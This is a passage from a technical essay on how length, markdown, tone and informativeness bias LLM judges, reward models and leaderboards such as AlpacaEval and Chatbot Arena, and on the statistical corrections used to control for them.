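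An answer counts as more informative if it goes further beyond a minimal reply, by adding explanations, facts, context or examples. To label the pairs, Zou and colleagues asked GPT-4o which answer was more informative, without showing it the image. They then split the pairs by whether the annotators had chosen that answer:

$$\text{Informativeness bias} = \text{Acc}_{\text{more informative chosen}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{less informative chosen}}$$

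The bias is the difference between a judge's rate of agreement with the annotators on pairs where they chose the more informative answer and its rate on the other pairs. GPT-4o's rates were 85.3% and 26.3%, for a bias of 59.0 points.

The second group made up 32% of the pairs, so the annotators picked the more informative answer 68% of the time, while GPT-4o must have picked it about 82% of the time. GPT-4o also barely used the image. Its overall accuracy was 66.5% with the image and 65.5% without it.

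Matching the lengths of the two answers reduced GPT-4o's informativeness bias only from 59.0 to 44.6 points, and most of the bias also remained in three other judges. Controlling for length can therefore leave a large preference for confident detail. If restyled demonstrations teach a model to add unfounded specifics, its answers could still have an undeserved advantage over answers of the same length.

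The design can't show whether people have informativeness bias, because Zou and colleagues treat the annotators' choices as correct, which sets the human bias at zero by definition. They also assume that annotators who chose the less informative answer did so for its correctness, though some might have preferred it for being shorter. GPT-4o labelled the answers as well as judging them. The judging instructions, which the annotators also had, called for depth and detail as well as accuracy, so a judge that favours detail is partly following them, and its error is to give too much weight to detail that is false.

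Zou and colleagues propose a remedy that still rewards detail. The judge first corrects both answers against the image, merges the corrected versions into one reference, and then compares the original answers with it. GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators rose from 85.3% to 90.1% where they had chosen the more informative answer, and from 26.3% to 45.3% where they hadn't. Asking the judge to write its own reference from scratch worked less well, because it then rejected correct details that its reference omitted. At least for these questions, a judge can become stricter about accuracy without penalizing detail, although 45.3% is still below the 50% expected from guessing.

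### Whether style is part of quality

Nathan Lambert defends the value of style in *Style and information*, a chapter of his book on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers people prefer. In reply to critics who have dismissed RLHF as "just style transfer", he argues that people value style in its own right, which is why a retelling of familiar material can become a bestseller. He also argues that style is "intertwined with what the information is". His example is Meta's Llama 3 Instruct models, which scored extremely well on Chatbot Arena. Lambert writes that the accepted explanation is their more fun personality, and that if RLHF makes a model more fun, users have received something of value.

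This is a reasonable argument about products. Someone who chats with a model for pleasure is the best authority on whether the chat was pleasant. Layout can also be practical, since a cook with messy hands can find the next step more easily in a numbered list than in a paragraph. A score that removes those benefits would be an odd measure of the model's true quality.

The argument is weaker when the rater uses style as a clue to something else. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) examines LLM judges of scientific ideas using SciStyleBench, a benchmark that pairs versions of an idea that differ only in presentation. It argues that judges need to get better at assessing substance. If rewording a proposal moves it into the top few, the judge has made a mistake, because the laboratory would carry out the same idea either way. Similarly, Zou and colleagues treat a judge's preference for information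 as a fault when it outweighs correctness, even if the same preference is legitimate when both answers are correct.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. One way to separate the cases is by whether a rater would make the same choice after learning the relevant facts. A rater who picked the answer with the invented park name would presumably switch on learning that the name was false, because the preference depended on a mistake. But a rater who picked a bulleted list might still prefer it after learning that a paragraph contained the same information. None of these studies had raters choose again after learning the facts, so we don't know how many preferences would change.

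A third position is that the value of length depends on the question. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, argue that people usually want a long answer to an open-ended request such as "Explain to me like I'm five", but a direct answer to "What gives non-pepper things like garlic their spice?" They call the first kind length-sensitive and the second length-neutral. On this view, a correction that penalises length equally for both kinds would remove a real preference along with the bias.

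They tested this on reward models. Their own computes one score for quality and another for length, and then uses the question to decide how much the length score should count:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + w(x)\,\ell(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer, $q$ the quality score, $\ell$ the length score and $w$ the learned weight on length for that question. ODIN, an existing method, trains similar quality and length scores, then discards the length score. The table compares both methods with an ordinary reward model on human preferences from WebGPT, a set of answers to open-domain questions.

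| Reward model | Accuracy (%) | Errors when people chose the longer answer (%) | Errors when people chose the shorter answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2 | 19.5 | 64.2 |
| Length score discarded (ODIN) | 57.9 | 45.1 | 39.1 |
| Length weighted by question | 63.2 | 30.5 | 46.6 |

Discarding the length score lowered accuracy by 4.3 points, which is decent evidence that length carries information about what these annotators wanted. Weighting the score by question recovered the loss and raised accuracy one point above the ordinary reward model's. But in four further tests with other datasets or base models, the question-weighted model beat the ordinary one only once, although it beat ODIN every time.

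The experiment's labels are also only indirect evidence of which questions deserve long answers. Instead of asking users, Bu and colleagues counted a question as length-neutral if the annotators had chosen the shorter of its two answers, and as length-sensitive otherwise. The garlic question would have counted as length-sensitive if its longer answer had happened to be the better one. A separate analysis of Reddit posts provides better evidence, because the correlation between human ratings and length differed between academic advice, cooking, baking and legal advice. But long answers might get high ratings on a forum because its knowledgeable members write more.

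The three positions imply different standards for the same judge, so a report of length bias is incomplete unless it states which standard it used. In *MTalk-Bench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the longer reply 52.0% of the time. That is a small bias towards length compared with an even split, but it is 4.5 points below the rate for the people in the study, who picked the longer reply 56.5% of the time. Someone who accepts Bu and colleagues' argument would want the human rate for each kind of question, and someone who cares only about correctness would need to know which replies were right.

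### Naming the reader and the use

The dispute over when style counts as quality is easier to manage once the evaluator names a reader and a use. Based on the evidence, I would rest the rule on three written decisions rather than on personal taste: who will read the answers and what for, which features count as quality for that purpose, and which other features the evaluation will control.

The evaluator should make these decisions before seeing any scores, because afterwards they could easily conclude that readers value whatever the favoured model does.

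Some invented examples show how the decisions change with the reader:

| Reader and use | Counts as quality | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Gardener following instructions on a phone | Correct steps in order, conditions such as dry soil | Friendly opening, bold text, closing summary |
| Listener using a voice assistant | A complete answer that is short enough to remember | Markdown, optional detail |
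| Customer considering an investment | Accurate figures, risk warnings | Tone, headings |
| Panel choosing research ideas | Originality and soundness of the idea | Wording, layout, length |

The entries in the middle column need to be specific enough for a rater to check. *Human feedback is not gold standard* offers a useful starting point with a set of minimum requirements that apply to most tasks and annotators can judge. The set draws on the reasons crowd workers and experts gave for their ratings, on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation (under which repetition and falsehood are faults), and on problems that matter to users, such as refusals to answer. It leaves out ease of understanding as too subjective. But the main practical argument for lists and headings is that they make text easier to understand, so an evaluator who wants to credit layout needs a more concrete test,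 such as whether readers find the right step faster or make fewer mistakes when following it.

Length often reflects both useful content and padding. A gardener, for example, needs the advice about dry soil but not the cheerful opening. A regression on word count treats the two alike, so it could remove credit for the useful advice. An evaluator can instead credit useful content using a checklist of the facts and steps the reader needs, then control for the remaining length.

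The deserved gain also depends on the reader, and two people could be right to assign different gains to the same answers. In the invented experiment with marks out of ten, the deserved gain was 1.7 for a reader who valued the longer, listed form at 0.9 points. A listener, who gets nothing from the lists and has to sit through the extra words, might value that form at 0.3, for a deserved gain of 1.1.

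Most published comparisons use a benchmark that mixes many kinds of question, and they don't specify a reader. In these comparisons, the deserved gain lies between the effect at fixed style and the total effect only if the added length and formatting are worth something to the reader and the judge gives them at least as much credit as they deserve. The deserved gain is below the effect at fixed style if the extra words are a nuisance, and above the total effect if the judge penalises length that the reader needs.

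## Estimating the win rate at equal length

An evaluator who doesn't want to reward length in itself needs to remove its effect from the score. On AlpacaEval, the standard tool is the length-controlled win rate of Dubois and colleagues, which requires no new answers or verdicts. They fit a regression to the judge's existing verdicts to estimate how they vary with length, then use it to predict the win rate the model would have if its answers were as long as the reference answers.

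### The three terms

For each prompt, the regression predicts the probability $q$ that the judge prefers the answer of model $m$ to that of the baseline $b$:

$$q = \text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\tfrac{\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b)}{\text{std}(\text{len}(z_m)-\text{len}(z_b))}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

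The logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-u})$, converts log-odds into a probability. Log-odds of zero give 50%, and positive log-odds favour the tested model.

The model term, $\theta_m-\theta_b$, is the advantage over the baseline that the other two terms don't explain. It includes the effect of anything else that makes the judge favor the model's answers, such as accuracy or a cheerful tone.

The length term takes the difference in length between the two answers, divides it by the standard deviation of that difference, and applies the tanh function, which keeps the result between -1 and 1. A difference of one standard deviation becomes 0.76 and a difference of two becomes 0.96, so extra length soon has little further effect. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model vary with length.

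The instruction term accounts for differences in prompt difficulty. Here $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of prompt $x$, and $\psi$ lets difficulty affect some models more than others. Dubois and colleagues include this term mainly to make the other estimates more precise.

When the two answers have the same length, the length term is zero. Dropping it and averaging over the prompts gives the length-controlled win rate:

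$$\text{LC win rate} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{x}\text{logistic}(u_x), \qquad u_x = (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x + (\theta_m-\theta_b)$$

Here $u_x$ is what remains of the log-odds for prompt $x$, and $N$ is the number of prompts.

The result keeps two properties of a win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns 30% into 70%. Most simpler corrections, such as dividing the raw win rate by length, lose these properties.

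### Fitting the terms

Dubois and colleagues fit the regression in two stages. They first estimate the difficulty of each of the 805 prompts with a joint regression over every model on the leaderboard, fixing $\psi_m-\psi_b$ at one. They then keep those difficulties and estimate the remaining coefficients for each model separately, from that model's own comparisons, so adding a model to the leaderboard leaves the older scores unchanged. To avoid overfitting, they penalise large coefficients (L2 regularisation) and use five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the regression on four fifths of the data and checks it on the rest.

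A weak extra penalty on $\phi$ guards against cheating. A developer could cut most of a model's answers to a few characters and keep only the ones that beat the reference at about its own length. The full-length answers then win and the short ones lose, so a regression without the penalty predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%. Length control raised it to 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it, which is still more than triple the raw rate.

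### A worked example

Take a single prompt, ignore the instruction term, and suppose that the model term is 0.2 and $\phi$ is 0.6. The model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference, so the length term is 0.6 × 0.76, or 0.457 before rounding. The raw and controlled win rates are then

$$\text{logistic}(0.2+0.457)\approx 65.9\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{logistic}(0.2)\approx 55.0\%.$$

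The lead over 50% shrinks from 15.9 points to 5.0, so a little under a third of it survives.

A restyling experiment needs two such calculations, because the answers after plain and after restyled demonstrations are each compared with the reference. Here is an invented case, with $\phi$ again at 0.6:

| Demonstrations | Model term | Length term | Raw win rate (%) | Controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
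| Plain | -0.9 | -0.578 | 18.6 | 28.9 |
| Restyled | -0.6 | -0.457 | 25.8 | 35.4 |

Both sets of answers are shorter than the reference answers, so length control raises both scores. Shorter answers are realistic for a small base model. URIAL's answers with Llama-2-7b averaged 200 words on a different benchmark, while the reference answers average 2,049 characters, or roughly 340 words.

Controlling for length reduces the gain from restyling from 7.2 percentage points to 6.5, which is 90% of the original gain. In log-odds, the gain falls from 0.421 to 0.300, which is only 71%. The percentages differ because the control moves both win rates towards 50%, where a given change in log-odds corresponds to more percentage points than it does near 20%. When both win rates are low, a comparison in percentage points can therefore overstate how much of a restyling gain remains after controlling for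 length.

### What the validation supports

Dubois and colleagues compared the leaderboard's ranking of 38 models with the ranking from Chatbot Arena's human votes. Length control raised the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement is probably real, although a bootstrap test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The improvement suggests that GPT-4 Turbo, the judge, rewarded length more than Arena's voters did. It doesn't show that the control removed the right amount of length bias, since the voters may overvalue length too.

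Proprietary models, which tended to write shorter answers, moved up the ranking. An early GPT-4 version whose answers averaged 1,140 characters rose 20 places, as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. The models that fell furthest were mostly open ones trained on preferences, which fits the suspicion that their developers had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

A second test is closer to restyling, because it changes how one model writes. Dubois and colleagues told six models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible:

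| Model | Raw, concise (%) | Raw, verbose (%) | Controlled, concise (%) | Controlled, verbose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 6.8 |

GPT-4 Turbo is the baseline, so it scores 50% on both measures with its ordinary prompt. Asking it for detail instead of concision changed its raw win rate by 41.4 points and its length-controlled win rate by 9.7. For Mixtral, controlling for length almost eliminated the difference between the two prompts.

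The results for the other four models are less impressive. The gap for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 shrank only from 13.8 to 12.2 points, and the gap for GPT-3.5 Turbo grew from 5.4 to 6.2. Some of this comes from measuring low win rates in percentage points. In log-odds, GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap shrank by about a third and the older GPT-4's by about two fifths, but Alpaca's still grew slightly. Dubois and colleagues summarise the test by the spread of each model's three scores relative to their size, which fell from 25% to 10% on average. The package's documentation, PyPI's *alpaca eval*, gives about 21% and 6%. The average does not show how much the correction varies between models. For a base model with a low win rate, the rows for the weaker models are probably the better guide, and in those rows the control leaves much of the effect of a verbosity prompt in place.

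Some of the remaining penalty on short answers may be deserved, because an answer written to be as short as possible can leave out something the reader needed.

### When the answers barely overlap in length

The regression can separate length from the model's other qualities only if the model's answers vary in length relative to the reference. Suppose restyled demonstrations make every answer 80 to 140 words longer than the reference, with a standard deviation of 30 words. Dividing the differences by the standard deviation gives values from 2.7 to 4.7, and tanh maps them all to between 0.99 and 1. The length term is then nearly constant, like the model term, so the regression can estimate only their sum.

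If the model and length terms sum to 0.657, a model term of 0.2 with a length term of 0.457 fits the verdicts about as well as a model term of 0.6 with a length term of 0.057. The controlled win rates are 55.0% and 64.6% respectively. The regularisation determines which split is chosen, and Dubois and colleagues designed the extra penalty on $\phi$ so that the model term explains the verdicts first. A uniform increase in length can therefore go largely uncorrected and be counted as quality.

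With somewhat more variation in length, the regression can estimate the effect of length, but it may still be extrapolating. If nearly all of a model's answers are much shorter than the reference, the controlled win rate is a prediction about long answers that the model hardly ever wrote and may not be able to write well. The truncation attack exploits this weakness, since the few answers near the reference's length are a selected sample.

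One check is to look only at prompts where the two answers are already similar in length. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), a study of variation in judges' verdicts, recalculated several published claims based on AlpacaEval in two ways: first using only answers within 25% of the baseline's length, then using a logistic adjustment for each model, evaluated at zero length difference. The outcome differed from claim to claim. Using a subset of similar-length answers involves less extrapolation, but the subset may be small and its prompts may not be typical.

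Dubois and colleagues also tried averaging two win rates, one from prompts where the model's answer was longer and one from prompts where it was shorter. This "length-balanced" win rate had a correlation of 0.95 with Chatbot Arena. Truncating GPT-4's answers raised its length-balanced win rate by 40.8 points, compared with 8.5 points under the regression. When one of the two groups contains only a few answers, those answers still determine half of the score.

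### When length stands in for content

Even when response lengths overlap substantially, the length coefficient measures only an association. Setting the length term to zero therefore also removes credit for what Hu and colleagues call information mass, the amount of information in a response.

When GPT-4 Turbo was told to give detail, its answers beat its ordinary ones in 64.3% of comparisons before length control and 51.6% after. In a similar experiment by Hu and colleagues, people preferred GPT-4's detailed answers to its ordinary ones 61.6% of the time. The prompts and raters differed, so the comparison is rough, but the raw figure is much closer to what people chose. An evaluator who thinks those people were right to want the detail should not treat the length-controlled score as the deserved one.

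Human preferences alone can't show whether longer answers are better. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's guide, reproduces the benchmark's early comparison of judges with a panel of crowd workers. A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with the majority of the workers 62.2% of the time, while a single worker agreed with the majority of the others 65.7% of the time. Either length was a good sign of quality in those answers, or the workers used it as a shortcut. AlpacaEval's maintainers lean towards the second explanation and suspect that their annotation process was the cause.

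The opposite error is also possible. A base model that becomes incoherent may repeat itself, which makes its longest answers its worst. The regression would then attribute losses to length when incoherence caused them. The instruction term doesn't fix this, because it records only difficulty shared by all models, and this model may become incoherent on prompts that other models handle well. If a base model repeats itself after plain demonstrations but not after restyled ones, the two regressions could have quite different length coefficients even with the same judge.

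The regression also uses one $\phi$ for all of a model's prompts, although the value of length depends on the question, as Bu and colleagues argue.

### When formatting adds to the score

The regression has no term for lists, headings or bold text. If a model uses more lists in its longer answers, the length term may capture some of the judge's preference for lists. If it uses lists in every answer, their effect is included in the model term, and controlling for length removes none of it.

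The remaining 5.0-point lead in the worked example could be entirely due to formatting, if only the tested model used markdown and the judge shared GPT-4o's mild preference for it. GPT-4o had the weakest markdown preference of the five judges in *Judging the Judges*, and it gave markdown about a 55% win rate over the same content in prose. That is 0.2 in log-odds, the same size as the model term.

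AlpacaEval's judges seem to favor answers with lists. According to PyPI, when only one of the two answers contained a list, the original GPT-4 judge chose it 69% of the time, compared with 61% for the crowd workers. The answers also differed in content, so these figures don't isolate format bias. Dubois and colleagues note that other features can be added to the same regression, and LMSYS (2024), which ran Chatbot Arena, added style features to the regression behind its rankings.

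### Correcting scores without pairs

The length-controlled win rate needs pairwise verdicts, and its difficulty term also needs results from many models on the same prompts. For reward models, which score each response separately, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how scores change with length and subtracts the trend.

They assume that the score $r(x)$ of an answer is its true score plus a bias that depends only on its length $c(x)$:

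$$r(x) = r^*(x) + b(c(x))$$

To estimate the bias, they take the average score of answers of about the same length. A plain average depends heavily on how wide a range of lengths counts as "about the same", so their preferred version is a locally weighted regression. For each length, it fits a line through the nearest answers, giving the closest ones the most weight, then refits several times with less weight on outliers. If $\hat r(c)$ is the fitted score at length $c$, the corrected difference between two answers is

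$$\hat\Delta^* = \left[r(x_1)-r(x_2)\right] - \left[\hat r(c(x_1)) - \hat r(c(x_2))\right].$$

Suppose a 90-word answer scores 5.0 and a 200-word answer scores 7.0. In a large pool of other answers, those around 90 words average 5.1 and those around 200 words average 6.3. The length trend accounts for 1.2 points of the 2.0-point difference, which leaves 0.8.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on 33 reward models using RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. With the best-performing variant, which first subtracts a fixed penalty per character, the models' benchmark scores rose by 3.11 points on average, and the worst decline was about one point. Most of what the method removed on those pairs was therefore probably error. They also used eight reward models with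 a strong length bias to rank 184 models on AlpacaEval. The local regression brought the rankings about as close to Chatbot Arena's as the length-controlled regression did. With these eight reward models, the relative spread between concise, ordinary and verbose prompts was 9.0% to 11.8% after the local regression and 9.5% to 18.3% after the length-controlled regression.

Huang and colleagues openly assume that true quality does not depend on length on average, so their method treats the whole trend as bias. If longer answers in the pool are often better, the method wrongly lowers their scores. It also compares answers across models, so a tendency for stronger models to write more would count as bias too. The length-controlled regression avoids this second mistake because it estimates the length effect within each model.

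For restyling, the pool of scored answers should come from other models, or from the same model under prompts that vary its length without changing the demonstrations. If a researcher used only the answers from the experiment, nearly all the short answers would come from plain demonstrations and nearly all the long answers from restyled ones. The average score would be 5.0 at 90 words and 7.0 at 200, and the calibration would subtract the entire gain, including any real improvement. Huang and colleagues report that a few hundred scored answers are enough.

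The calibration might also suit the five-point scores of just-eval-instruct, but Huang and colleagues tested it on reward models and GPT-4's pairwise preferences, and five-point scores are coarser and have a ceiling. An answer that already has a 5 can't gain from extra length, so the trend would flatten near the top for reasons unrelated to the judge's preferences. Huang and colleagues also calibrated for counts of headings, lists and bold text, which raised RewardBench scores by a smaller 1.86 points. The more recent *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* trains the reward model itself to distinguish length requirements from preferences about meaning, so it doesn't help someone who has to use an existing judge.

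### AlpacaEval in 2026

Researchers still use AlpacaEval, but Klu reports that its official leaderboard results date from December 27, 2024, and include no frontier models from 2025 or 2026, although the software still gets small updates. The leaderboard's highest controlled win rate, 86.46%, comes from an adversarial entry built to show that the benchmark can be gamed.

The judge is a bigger problem for new work. The published scores use the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and reference. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user writes that OpenAI shut this version down on March 26, 2026. The reference answers still exist as files, and anyone can recompute the controlled win rate from stored verdicts. But a newly restyled model needs new verdicts from another judge. The software gained a GPT-4.1 option in August 2025, and Klu rightly warns that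 results from that option are not comparable with the published ones.

Rankings may carry over to a new judge better than win rates do. When Dubois and colleagues repeated the evaluation with Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges, five models came out in the same order each time. But Mistral Large's controlled win rate was 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 28.2% with Claude and 45.5% with itself. The number of points that restyling is found to add therefore depends on the judge.

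New papers still use the benchmark. *SP^2DPO* (2026), on training models from preferences, reports both raw and length-controlled win rates. *Finite Resources False Discovery Rate Control in Structured Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) uses the 805 prompts and 12 models from 2024 and 2025 to test a statistical method. *Pinned and Still Unstable* raises the concern that a judge can change its verdict on the same pair. Length control can't help with that because it adjusts the average without changing individual verdicts.

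A new restyling comparison done this way should have one current judge compare both sets of answers with the reference, and should refit the regression from scratch, because the stored prompt difficulties come from the old judge's verdicts. The length coefficient may also change sign. The five 2026 judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested marked padded answers down, so a similar judge could give a negative $\phi$ to a restyled model that pads its answers. If the restyled answers are longer than the reference, setting the length term to zero would then raise the score, and the controlled gain could exceed the raw one.

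## Separating markdown from model strength in pairwise votes

Controlling for length alone leaves a rater's preference for headings, bold text and lists in the score. Chatbot Arena's style control adds length and markdown counts to the Bradley-Terry model that turns the leaderboard's votes into ratings. This estimates how much these features contribute to a model's wins separately from the model's strength. In principle the method can do the same for restyled demonstrations, but an experiment that compares only plain and restyled versions rarely contains enough information to separate the two effects.

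### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model gives every competitor one number, its strength $\beta$. The probability that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{logistic}(\beta_A - \beta_B)$$

Two equally strong models each win half the time. If A beats B in 60% of votes, their strengths differ by 0.405 in log-odds. If B also beats C in 60% of votes, the differences add up to 0.811, so the statistical model predicts that A would beat C in 69% of votes, even if nobody compared them. This makes it possible to rank models that faced different opponents.

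An ordinary logistic regression finds the model strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Each vote is one row of data, with +1 in the column of the model on the left, -1 in the column of the model on the right and 0 everywhere else. Only differences between strengths matter, so leaderboards fix one model's score at an arbitrary value and measure the others relative to it.

The weakness of $\beta$ here is that it includes everything that wins votes. If voters like bullet points, a model that uses many of them will look stronger.

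### Adding the style terms

In August 2024, Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang published the extension in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* It adds a term for each of four features, namely the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of headings, bold elements and lists:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \text{logistic}\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_{k,A}-f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A}+f_{k,B}}\right)$$

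Here $f_{k,A}$ is the amount of feature $k$ in A's answer, and $\gamma_k$ is that feature's effect on the vote. The regression estimates the strengths and the style coefficients together.

Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. A 20-token gap counts as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens. AlpacaEval's length term would treat the two gaps alike. The outer normalisation puts the four features on a common scale so their coefficients can be compared.

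The proportional measure is cruder for markdown. If one answer has no headings, the ratio is 1 whether the other has one heading or twenty. If neither answer has headings, the ratio is 0/0 and the analyst has to set it to zero.

All the models share one set of style coefficients, whereas AlpacaEval's regression estimates a separate length coefficient for each model. Sharing them assumes that voters value an extra list equally whichever model wrote it, but it also means that votes on one model help to estimate the style effects for another.

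LMSYS fitted the model three times, with different features each time:

| Features in the model | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest coefficient, eight times that of lists, the next largest. If the normalisation is the usual division by the standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal one would win 56% of votes.

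The markdown coefficients are much larger when the regression leaves out length. The coefficient for lists more than triples, from 0.031 to 0.111. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so without a length term, the list coefficient includes some of the effect of length. The 0.111 therefore isn't good evidence that voters care much about lists, and even the 0.031 could partly reflect some other omitted feature that tends to accompany lists.

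### Which models rose and fell

The control changed the 2024 leaderboard considerably. These are some models' ranks before and after LMSYS applied all four terms, on all prompts and on the harder ones. Models can share a rank.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
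| Grok-2 | 2 → 5 | 2 → 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models that had been level with much larger ones, fell the most. Claude 3 Opus rose the most. The post also describes Llama 3.1 405B as rising substantially, but its overall rank did not change, and it gained only one place on hard prompts.

Claude 3 Opus's overall rank depended on which style features were controlled for. Controlling for markdown alone would have put it 8th, and controlling for length alone would have put it 14th. Nobody knows its true rank without style effects, so the data can't show which correction is best.

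The text leaderboard now appears to apply style control by default. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a third-party tracker, labels the style-controlled text ranking of October 28, 2026 the "default view". Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* also suggests this. In August 2025 it announced that the leaderboard for search-based answers would default to ordinary Bradley-Terry because style had different effects there, an announcement that would hardly be needed if ordinary Bradley-Terry were already the norm. The changelog starts in July 2025 and records no switch for the text leaderboard, so the change was probably earlier. Arena still publishes the text ranking both ways. Readers need to know which version a quoted Arena score comes from, because correcting the default score for style again would count the correction twice.

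### Tone and emojis

Restyled demonstrations often change an answer's tone as well as its layout. URIAL's, for example, have friendly openings. None of the four original terms measures tone, so any advantage from friendliness is counted as part of the model's strength.

LMArena, the company that grew out of the LMSYS project, extended the control to tone in April 2025. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the tone of each model's replies on a five-step scale, and adds a term to the regression for each step and one for the number of emojis. The table gives the coefficients with and without controls for length and markdown.

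| Feature | With length and markdown | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral | -0.0258 | -0.0463 |
| Negative | -0.0428 | -0.0516 |
| Very negative | -0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Emojis | -0.0039 | -0.0048 |

Voters favoured a warm tone, but length had a much larger effect, with a coefficient of 0.2381. Emojis had almost no effect once tone was in the model. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, both known for expressive answers, dropped in rank, and Claude 3.7 rose.

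The effect of tone looks larger in the uncorrected win rates, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These rates don't adjust for length or for which models wrote the answers, so they probably overstate the effect.

A reply's tone is also hard to separate from the question it answers. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time, and LMArena suggests that some users had asked for an insult and received a good one. Its example of a very negative reply is a statement that nobody ever transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge. The reply is correct, and its bluntness is largely a response to a nonsensical question. A coefficient for tone therefore reflects such cases as well as any real preference for warmth.

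### Loading time

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard with a different set of controls. Users of Scale AI's chat application occasionally see two answers to their latest message, one from the model they were already using and one from another model, and choose between them. The regression controls for which model was already in use and includes three style terms, which are the differences in token count, number of markdown elements and loading time. Unlike Arena, it uses plain differences rather than proportions.

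Length made a large difference to the uncorrected results. The answer on the left won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. In the fitted model, longer answers, more markdown and longer loading times all went with more wins, but Scale AI doesn't publish the coefficients. It does publish the ranks under each control:

| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
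|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and fell in the ranking when Scale AI controlled for length. OpenAI's o3 often left out markdown, so controlling for markdown moved it from 9th to 5th. But o3 was also slow, and controlling for length, markdown and speed together put it back in 9th. A model's rank under one control can therefore be a poor guide to its rank under several.

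Scale AI suggests that users prefer slow answers because they take the delay as a sign of careful thought. The slow answers may instead have been better. The "thinking" versions of Claude, which reason at length before they reply, beat the ordinary versions on harder prompts, so the loading-time term may remove some of their real advantage.

A restyling experiment has a similar problem if raters watch the answers appear, because a longer answer takes longer to finish. Showing both answers only once they are complete avoids this.

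### Style control for an LLM judge

The same regression works when an LLM judge supplies the verdicts. Ecosyste.ms' *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a copy of the Arena-Hard benchmark's documentation, lists style control as an added feature. In version 0.1, GPT-4 Turbo is the judge and an early GPT-4 provides the baseline answers. Style control treats each verdict as a vote between the tested model and the baseline, and adds the differences in length and markdown between their answers to the regression.

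The style coefficients then describe the judge's preferences, not those of Arena's voters. Judges differ so much in their preference for markdown that anyone who changes the judge has to refit the coefficients.

An evaluator can also add terms for biases other than length and markdown. In May 2026 Arena found that, in votes cast partway through a conversation, voters favoured the answer on the left and models had an advantage if a model from the same organisation had produced the earlier turns. It added a term for each bias. Similar terms could be included for an LLM judge that favours the first answer or its own model family.

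### Plain and restyled versions as two models

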